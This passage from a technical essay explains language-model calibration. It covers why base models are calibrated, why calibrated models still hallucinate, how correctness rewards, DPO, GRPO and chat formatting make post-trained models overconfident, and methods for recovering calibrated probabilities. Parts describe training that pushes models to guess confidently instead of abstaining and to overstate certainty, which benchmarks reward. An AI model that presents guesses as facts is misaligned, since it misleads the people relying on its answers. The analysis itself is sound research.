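| The corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed | Proved that they are easy to compute; assumed that they are easy to learn |
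| Pretraining leaves no easily learned correction unmade | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker statement |
| The test questions resemble the pretraining text | Assumed |

The second step is needed because a model writes one token at a time. To make Jupiter answers less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities of the first token, before it has written an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the right factor for each token, before rescaling, is

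1 + (eᵗ − 1)g,

where g is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will end up in the largest group. Lowering a confidence of 0.70 to 0.60 requires eᵗ = 0.643. If the reply begins with "Jupiter", g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it begins with "Saturn", g is 0 and the factor is 1. If it begins with "The", after which the model is still 70% likely to say Jupiter, the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, "Jupiter" loses a seventh of its probability, "Saturn" gains a third, and "The" stays the same.

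The network can therefore make the correction if it can predict its own answer, even when it can't tell whether that answer is right. Predicting the answer should be easy for the capital of France, but it is much harder for a long calculation, where the network usually can't predict the result before working through the steps. So the theory predicts calibration for direct answers but not for chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first.

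Pretraining may not find every easy correction. Image classifiers also train on the log score, yet some are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it starts to rise, while developers of classifiers often continue for as long as accuracy improves. Small errors also have little effect on the score. If confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.68, correcting the gap improves the average log score by only about 0.0009.

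The argument covers only the model's confidence in its most common answer. Calibrating the whole distribution over possible answers would require a far larger family of corrections, which Nakkiran and colleagues think is too large for a network to learn.

### Calibration is not evidence for locality

This reasoning does not depend on the log score being local. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality to any proper loss, although the form of the correction changes with the loss. With two possible answers, lowering an overconfident probability from 0.70 to 0.60 improves the expected Brier score by 0.02, so training on the Brier score would also reward the correction. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also notes that minimising a variety of losses leads to calibration.

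Finding that base models are calibrated therefore supports the view that training on a proper score works as expected, but it gives no reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score. To learn whether locality makes a difference, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different proper scores and compare them. Because the Brier score corrects confident mistakes only weakly, training on it might leave more miscalibration in practice, but that would result from how training proceeds rather than from what the score rewards.

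### Which models are calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each evaluation used up to 10,000 questions, with 50 replies to each.

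Every prompt began with five solved examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a complete sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought. The researchers measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids hard boundaries between bins.

| Model and style of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Base model, word or phrase | Well calibrated in nearly every case |
| Base model, complete sentence | Well calibrated in nearly every case |
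| Base model, chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, direct answer | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were calibrated whatever their size, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size, so results for one measure of confidence may not hold for another.

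The chain-of-thought models were underconfident for the reason given in the worked example. On GSM8K, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many individual chains of reasoning went wrong. The same base models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics wasn't the cause.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed explanation more directly. They trained a small add-on to a base model, known as a LoRA adapter, to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. They did this for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and all three styles of answer on GSM8K. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted its answers well, and poorly calibrated where it didn't. The poorly calibrated cases mostly used chain of thought, but they also included the smallest model answering in sentences. Training the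 adapter doesn't require correct answers, so a developer could use this test to find where calibration is likely to be poor before collecting them.

The study compared three models from one lineage to separate the effects of the stages of post-training. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is the base model, zephyr-7b-sft-full adds supervised fine-tuning, and zephyr-7b-dpo-full adds DPO after that. The base model and the supervised model were much better calibrated than the DPO model. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the log score and DPO doesn't use a proper score. But this is only one lineage, and the theory doesn't imply that other kinds of training must break calibration.

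Results on multiple-choice questions are similar but less uniform. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised calibration error in most of the model families they tested, but not in Mistral. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. ECE can still be low if this constant confidence happens to match the model's accuracy, so Müller and colleagues also plot the distribution of confidences.

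Base models are usually better calibrated than their instruction-tuned versions, but not always. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight such pairs on sorting users' requests by purpose. Tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.173 to 0.066. The study approximated confidence from free text, so the result doesn't contradict the Nakkiran study, but it shows that a base model can be poorly calibrated on a particular task with a particular measure.

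Agreement among repeated answers may also remain a better measure of uncertainty after post-training than the Nakkiran study suggests. Müller and colleagues compared four methods over 685,000 responses from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and found that only agreement was well calibrated. But their task differed from the Nakkiran study's, because models judged each multiple-choice option separately, with ten responses per option. Their main measure of calibration was also the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when the two don't match. If a model's accuracy rises in a straight line from 50% to 80% as its confidence rises from 0% to 100%, the correlation is perfect, but the model is badly calibrated at most confidence levels.

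The five solved examples in the Nakkiran prompts probably matter as well. A base model's probabilities match its confidence in the facts only when it is predicting a reliable writer, and five correct answers in a row are good evidence that the writer is reliable. Calibration should fail where the training text is systematically wrong, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

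### Long passages

Calibration over short answers doesn't extend to long passages. If a model's uncertainty about text were right on average, its average log loss on its own writing, called its entropy, would equal its average log loss on human writing. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models with up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. Over the course of a passage, the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising and the text became less coherent.

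Because pretraining uses teacher forcing, a model is never trained to continue its own mistakes. Cao and colleagues suggest that it sometimes writes a token that was rare in training, which makes its later predictions less certain. Larger models did little better on ordinary text. At a typical rate of improvement, reducing the gap tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. Models improved faster on programs, which contain fewer rare tokens.

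This is an exception to the argument that training finds every improvement, because pretraining can miss improvements that are hard to carry out one token at a time. Suppose we raise the model's probability for each whole text to the power β and rescale. The derivative of the loss at β = 1 is the loss on human text minus the model's entropy. That is negative here, so a β slightly above 1 would lower the loss. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already described a correction that doesn't raise perplexity. But rescaling whole texts requires a sum over every possible text, which is far too large to compute. Because pretraining can miss hard corrections like this one, the theory of semantic calibration needs the corrections to be easy.

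### Why calibrated models produce falsehoods

A calibrated model is wrong on 40% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.60, but the reader of a single reply doesn't see that confidence. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, a calibrated forecast gives each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. When asked for the birthday, the model still writes one date, which is almost certainly wrong.

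Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. On its own, each reply looks like a fact, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, work out how often a base model should make up such facts. They use an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, a year after Good proposed the log score. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthdays appear there only once. Then about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays don't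 appear there at all. Real documents include these birthdays, so a model that imitates them will too, but it has to guess the dates. About 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, even if every training document was correct.

Kalai and colleagues extend this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Let r be the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, N the number of training examples, and m the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. If the facts follow no pattern, then with at least 99% probability

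error rate ≥ r − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With r = 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the error rate is at least 18%. Some calibrated model provably has an error rate of at most about r, so the bound is close to the best possible.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it hadn't seen, but δ would then be large. The threshold in the definition of δ is 1/m, here 1/364. This cautious model gives all its probability to replies above the threshold. Real documents state the unseen birthdays, and the model gives those replies zero probability, so 20% of real replies fall below the threshold. That makes δ 0.2 and reduces the bound to zero. The model would also have an infinite log loss, because it gives zero probability to replies that people wrote.

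The birthday result is a special case of a more general inequality. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, and suppose that the training data contain only valid texts. Make a test from equal numbers of real texts and randomly chosen errors, and classify a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier is wrong at a rate e, then

error rate ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ.

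Twice the classifier's error rate is the share of errors it accepts plus the share of real texts it rejects. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so its total probability of writing an accepted error is at least the share of errors accepted. The model's total probability for rejected texts is within δ of their share of real texts. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest are errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality. A base model therefore produces errors wherever its probabilities can't separate valid statements from plausible false ones.

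The bound based on facts that appear only once in the training data explains some falsehoods better than others. Most country capitals appear many times in the data, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear several times, on publication lists and authors' own pages, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and Vempala point out that these errors are not statistically necessary, and suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

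Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that makes no errors can't be calibrated, and that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. By calibration they mean that the model's own writing matches real text, as measured by δ, not that its confidence in its answers matches their accuracy. A system that declined to guess obscure birthdays, gave all its other answers with 95% confidence, and got 95% of them right would have an ECE of zero, however large its δ.

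A developer could build such a system around an unchanged base model by sampling several answers and replying only when enough of them agree. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version on four recent post-trained models, comparing two answers and withholding the reply if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, which most benchmarks use to score models.

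## Why post-training makes models overconfident

Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward optimises accuracy too. The reward amounts to an improper score, so a model that starts out calibrated gets more reward by becoming overconfident. Preference training, the chat format and one detail of a popular training algorithm also make models more overconfident.

### The correctness reward is the linear score

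Suppose a model answers A, B or C with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. If A is right, the model's average reward over its own samples is π₁. This is the linear score, which equals the probability the model gave to the right answer.

When the network can recognise and answer a question, the linear and log scores agree: both are highest when the right answer has a probability of 1. They differ on questions the network can't tell apart. Suppose that among such questions, A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. If the model gives answer i with probability πᵢ, and that answer is right with probability qᵢ, the average reward is Σᵢ πᵢqᵢ. As with the linear score earlier, the optimum is (1, 0, 0), which earns 0.60, while (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) earns 0.46.

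Training heads towards that optimum even from a perfectly calibrated start. The derivative of the average reward R with respect to the logit of answer j is

πⱼ(qⱼ − R),

which is 0.084 for A, −0.048 for B and −0.036 for C when the model's probabilities match the frequencies. Under the log score all three derivatives would be zero. Under the correctness reward, A's logit keeps rising relative to the others for as long as B and C have any probability left.

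*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, without a term that rewards varied output, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single written response. The proof shows only that some optimal model does. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" both earn a reward of 1, every way of dividing the probability between them is equally good. The reward therefore pushes semantic confidence towards 1, but not necessarily the probability of any one wording. The paper also explains how near-certainty could spread beyond the training questions. A network's logits change gradually as the question changes, but altering one number in a maths problem can change the right answer abruptly.

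A correctness reward also discourages "I don't know", which scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a passable answer that contains a false claim.

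### Adding a penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p be the starting model's distribution and b the strength of the penalty. Training then maximises

Σᵢ πᵢqᵢ − b Σᵢ πᵢ ln(πᵢ/pᵢ).

Moving a tiny amount of probability from answer j to answer i changes this by an amount proportional to [qᵢ − b ln(πᵢ/pᵢ)] − [qⱼ − b ln(πⱼ/pⱼ)]. At the optimum no such move helps, so the bracketed quantity is the same for every answer. Solving for πᵢ gives

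πᵢ ∝ pᵢ exp(qᵢ/b).

The table applies this to a model that starts out calibrated, with p and q both equal to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Penalty strength b | Optimal probabilities of A, B and C | Share of sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.680, 0.252, 0.069 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.749, 0.205, 0.046 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.975, 0.024, 0.001 | 59% |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 60% |

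With b = 0.1, the 0.3 difference between A's and B's chances of being right multiplies the odds of A over B by e³, or about 20, so A goes from twice as likely as B to 40 times as likely. A stronger penalty reduces the loss of calibration, but no finite value of b prevents it. The penalty also does little to preserve "I don't know" as a response. If the model had begun by abstaining 30% of the time and divided the other 70% among the answers in the same proportions, it would abstain 0.2% of the time at the optimum with b = 0.1.

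Ma and colleagues measured how confidence changed as they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a correctness reward. They tested the model on AIME24, a set of competition problems, with eight attempts at each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model had already been through post-training, so it was badly overconfident before the experiment. They define confidence as the probability of the whole response, but their figures are probably averages per token, because a 1,000-token solution with every token at 0.999 would have a probability of only 0.37.

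### Raters who prefer confidence

In preference training, the reward comes from a model of people's choices, which can favour an answer for reasons other than its truth. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct (cited in Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*). Even a small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 to any reply that sounds certain, and b is 0.1. By the formula for the penalised optimum, the odds of a certain-sounding reply rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that sounded certain in 20% of its replies before training would then do so in 65%, even if its answers were no more accurate.

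Preference training can also concentrate probability when the raters have no such bias. A reward model usually treats the difference between two responses' rewards as the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer response X to Y, the difference is ln 1.5. With b = 0.1, a model that started with X and Y equally likely would end up with odds of 1.5¹⁰ to 1 in favor of X, or a probability of about 98%. Only b = 1 would reproduce the raters' 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues, who call this concentration "preference collapse" and say it causes miscalibration.

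Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum. Its loss is a log score, but it scores a forecast of which of two responses the rater chose, so it isn't a proper score for the model's distribution over answers. If each pair has been rated only once, the data record every preference as certain, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this growth matters by limiting it. In Mistral-7B, trained for several passes over the data, the limit reduced the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

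### Dividing by the standard deviation

A proper reward can also produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes responses with a positive result more likely.

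*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) studied GRPO on events whose outcomes are partly random. The model writes a probability that the event will happen and its reward is the log score of that number, so reporting the probability it believes should earn the highest expected reward. GRPO removes this incentive when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a group contains the reports 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

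| Report | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it doesn't | Average advantage without dividing | Average advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.012 | 0.45 |

Training favours the honest report of 0.7 without the division, but 0.8 with it. The three log scores have a standard deviation of 0.284 when the event doesn't happen and 0.118 when it does. Dividing by these numbers multiplies the penalty for overconfidence by about 3.5 and the reward for it by about 8.5. As the reports rise, this imbalance grows and pushes them higher.

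In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers, GRPO drove every report to the lowest or highest value allowed, 0.01 or 0.99. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for the same algorithm without the division by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B on real experimental results to predict whether disrupting a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%). Two algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

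A correctness reward is improper whether or not GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so these experiments don't show that the division causes the overconfidence when a model is trained on such a reward. On a question that the model gets right with probability x, the standard deviation is √(x(1 − x)). With large groups, dividing by it replaces the linear score x with s(x) = 2 arcsin √x. This local score is also improper, because x·s′(x) = √(x/(1 − x)) isn't constant. In the running example, its optimum is still (1, 0, 0). Leaving out the division does make GRPO safe to use with a proper reward.

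### Answers presented as the model's own

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave well-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration, with histograms from before and after reinforcement learning. The histograms can't show whether the harm came from the changed parameters or from the chat format, which labels each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of the changed parameters from that of the chat format. They tested six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probabilities the models gave to options with how often those options were right. The base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062. The instruction-tuned versions averaged 0.193 with the same plain prompt and 0.220 in the chat format, so most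 of the increase came from the parameters. The size of the increase varied widely between models. From the base model to the tuned model in the chat format, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

The chat format also affects a model's confidence when it is asked for directly. The researchers showed the tuned models a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, by 16 points with the P(True) method, 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points for phrases such as "somewhat high".

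In ordinary use, a model could reasonably be somewhat more confident in its own answers, since they are right more often than options picked at random. Here the researchers tested all four options in both positions, so exactly a quarter of the answers in each position were right. The assistant's label therefore gave no information about whether an answer was right, but it raised the models' ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method.

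### Confident errors on factual questions

In the largest of these comparisons, Huang and colleagues asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and things. The models always generated their most likely next token, and their confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Each cell gives the base model's figure followed by the tuned model's.

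| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

Accuracy fell in every pair, which accounts for part of the rise in ECE. If the tuned Mistral-Nemo model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.74, compared with about 0.58 for the base model. ECE would then have risen from 0.017 to 0.264 because confidence rose by roughly 16 points and accuracy fell by 10.

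Huang and colleagues' measure of confidence also favours wordy answers. If a model gives a city's name a probability of 0.4 and writes nothing else, its measured confidence is 0.4. If it puts the same name in a six-token sentence whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, its measured confidence is 0.85. Chat models tend to write sentences, so some of their apparent overconfidence could come from predictable filler.

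A second experiment helps separate these effects. Huang and colleagues gave three of the tuned models the same bare prompts as the base models. Confident errors were still 13.7 times as common as in the base model for Mistral-7B, 6.0 times for LLaMA-3-8B and 4.1 times for Qwen3-8B. They conclude that changes to the parameters account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts support this only weakly. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the extra confident errors in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The direction of the effect is clear, but the exact multiples are uncertain because the counts differ between the two experiments. In its chat format, the tuned Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in one and 924 in the other.

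They also followed one LLaMA lineage through its stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the distribution over the first token of the answer, and preference training then widened the gap between the top token and the others. This fits the Mistral lineage in the Nakkiran study, where most of the loss of calibration came with DPO.

### Choosing an answer and forecasting it

All of these comparisons check a probability against how often the answer is right, which makes sense if the probability is a forecast. After reinforcement learning, a model's distribution over answers is better described as a policy, a rule for choosing what to do. A doctor who thinks a rash is 60% likely to be eczema and 30% likely to be psoriasis treats every such patient for eczema first, rather than choosing treatments at random in those proportions. The doctor can still tell them that the diagnosis is only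 60% likely. Similarly, if a model gives A a 60% chance, its best policy is to always answer A. This raises its share of right answers to 60%, from the 46% it would get by sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities.

In Bereket and Leskovec's setup, a model writes its forecast as a number, and the token probability of that number is separate from the forecast. For an event with a 70% chance, the best policy under the log score is to write "70%" every time. The token probability of "70%" would then be close to 1, while the forecast would be 0.70 and well calibrated. The overconfidence they found with GRPO is a real failure of forecasting, because GRPO distorted the written forecasts themselves.

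Whether a model answers at all is also a matter of policy. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A model with the same knowledge as Mythos 5 could produce this pattern by answering when it is less confident. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, slightly less than half of the additional answers were right.

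Other recent system cards offer less evidence. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only cases that users had flagged, and a sample selected that way can't show how well confidence matches accuracy in ordinary use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2 is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". That remark comes from a biology exercise in which the model overestimated how original small variations on existing work were, and it isn't a measurement of calibration in the statistical sense.

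Sharp token probabilities can still contain information about uncertainty. With b = 0.1, the penalised optimum turns a 60% chance of being right into a probability of 0.975. On a second question, where the chances are (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), it gives the top answer more than 0.99999. Both numbers are far too high, but the answer more likely to be right still gets the higher one. Anyone who knew b and knew that the starting model was calibrated could recover the original probabilities, because p·exp(p/b) increases with p.

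Huang and colleagues' counts suggest that real models keep much of this information. In the five tuned models, answers with at least 0.95 confidence were right 74% to 89% of the time, and the rest were right 22% to 34% of the time. Confidence of 0.95 or more therefore badly overstates how often the models are right, but it still sorts likely right answers from likely wrong ones quite well.

Their results from repeated sampling look much worse. They measured how much a model's sampled answers varied in meaning, and how well this variation separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned models, barely better than chance. When they drew ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the tuned models repeated the same false name 68% of the time.

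The sampling settings may explain part of the fall. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90%. If each answer were a single token, a model with probabilities of 0.975 and 0.99999 for its top answers to two questions would give ten identical answers to each, so the samples would not show the difference in the token probabilities. The task also differs from the one on which Müller and colleagues found agreement to be well calibrated.

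Some evidence does point to a real loss. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage, and the average ECE was 0.39 for base models and 0.61 for tuned models in the chat format. Because they were asking for a forecast, the error can't be explained by a model choosing its best answer instead of reporting a probability. But the base models were already poor at the task, and a tuned model may have learned to write high numbers without losing the internal information that would justify lower ones.

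Huang and colleagues looked for such information by applying the output layer to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. Among answers with a final confidence of at least 95%, right and wrong ones developed similarly from layer to layer, so the method gave no early warning of an error. The result doesn't show whether a trained probe could tell them apart. A correctness reward doesn't train a network to represent whether its best answer has a 60% or a 95% chance of being right, unless the difference helps it choose what to write.

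## Recovering calibrated probabilities after post-training

A developer can often correct a post-trained model's confidence without changing the main reward. The simplest method changes only the prompt. Models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest putting the answer in the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. This requires no labels or training. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it lowered ECE by 0.08 to 0.11, depending on how they asked. Much of the overconfidence remains, though. When the open models rated a question's four options one at a time, the ratings should have added up to 100%. The average totals were roughly 198% to 315% with the answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% with them in the user's turn.

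### Temperature scaling

Temperature usually controls how varied a model's writing is, but it can also correct the model's confidence. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes sampling temperature, which people adjust by feel, from the temperature used in temperature scaling, which is fitted to questions with known answers. The developer records the model's logits z on held-out questions and picks the temperature τ at which softmax(z/τ) gets the best average log score. This τ affects only the reported confidence, so the model can still write at its usual temperature.

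Suppose a model answers 1,000 held-out yes-or-no questions. It gives its answer a probability of 0.99 on 500 of them and gets 430 right, and 0.90 on the other 500 and gets 350 right. The gap between the two logits is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60, in the first group and ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20, in the second. The log score is best at a temperature of τ ≈ 2.55, which shrinks the gaps to 1.80 and 0.86. The confidences become 0.86 and 0.70, matching the accuracies. ECE falls from 0.165 to 0.002, but AUROC stays at 0.62 because the answers keep the same order of confidence.

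One temperature works here because post-training multiplied both gaps by about the same factor. A correctness reward with a KL penalty multiplies gaps by different factors. With a penalty weight of b = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the log-probability gap between the top two answers by 5.3 when the original probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and by 3.9 when they are (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), so no single temperature restores both.

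A temperature that suits one set of questions may also fail on another where the model is less accurate. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that ECE was 0.089 higher on average when the temperature came from a different dataset. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) therefore refits the temperature for each model on every new dataset or domain. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a recipe for building decision models, fits separate temperatures for multiple-choice, yes-or-no and scoring questions, and keeps each at 1 or above so that the correction can't make a model more confident.

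### The base model as a reference

Labelled questions are expensive in fields such as medicine. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model's probabilities instead of labels. On multiple-choice questions, its method sets the temperature to the value that brings the post-trained model's distribution closest to the base model's in KL divergence.

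They fit the temperature only on questions where both models pick the same option. Suppose that on a two-option question, the post-trained model gives A 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.40. Raising the temperature can lower 0.95 towards 0.5 but never below it, so the closest match requires an infinite temperature. Including questions like this would push the fitted temperature too high and leave the post-trained model underconfident.

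Luo and colleagues incorrectly state that, for any number of options n, the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's top answer a probability below 1/n. With three options, if the post-trained probabilities are (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the base model's are (0.30, 0.69, 0.01), the best temperature is about 1.03. It still makes sense to leave out cases where the two models' top answers differ, because the base model's confidence in its own answer is a poor guide to the accuracy of a different one.

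On MMLU, the method reduced the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Scaling with labels reduced it only to 0.098, possibly because each of the 57 subjects had few labelled questions. The reference model can come from another company. Luo and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 12B base model to reduce the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

For open questions, Tan and colleagues feed the post-trained model's answer to the base model and use the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This requires running a second model. A version that takes less compute trains a linear map from the post-trained model's final-layer activations to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer. Training the map requires questions but no answer key.

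For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031 with the second model and to 0.039 with the map, close to the 0.023 from temperature scaling with labels. On Natural Questions, another factual dataset, both versions left ECE at about 0.25, compared with 0.046 for temperature scaling with labels. A calibrated base model doesn't guarantee a calibrated result, because an average over tokens isn't the probability that an answer is right.

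The approach works poorly for models that reason at length. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) used base models to score the answers of five Qwen3 reasoning models, with poor results for all of them. For the smallest, AUROC was 0.47 with only the answer scored and 0.39 with the reasoning included, both worse than chance. The paper suggests this is because long reasoning is too unlike what the base model would write, and because the post-trained model has become far more capable than the base model.

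### A separate classifier or probe

A developer can also train a small model to predict whether each answer is right, instead of adjusting existing probabilities. Zollo and colleagues trained such probes on the last activations of nine reasoning models, using 400 labelled questions per dataset. They fit a logistic regression on half the questions, then used the other half to adjust its predictions with isotonic regression. This method replaces each prediction with the observed accuracy among similar predictions, under the constraint that a higher prediction can't get a lower confidence.

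They also trained probes without labels, to predict whether a second answer to the same question would agree with the first. One comparison gives little information about a question, but hundreds of them together show how agreement varies with the activations. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset.

| Source of confidence | Needs labels | ECE | AUROC |
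|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities rescaled to predict agreement | No | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Probe trained on agreement | No | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Same probe, using another model's activations | No | 0.083 | 0.705 |
| Probe trained on correctness | Yes | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | No | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Rescaling cut ECE by about two thirds but did not improve AUROC. It wouldn't help someone withhold the least reliable tenth of a model's answers, because nearly the same answers would still rank lowest. The probes improved both measures. Sampling 100 more answers was best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it took far more computation per question. All the methods based on agreement fail when a model keeps repeating the same mistake.

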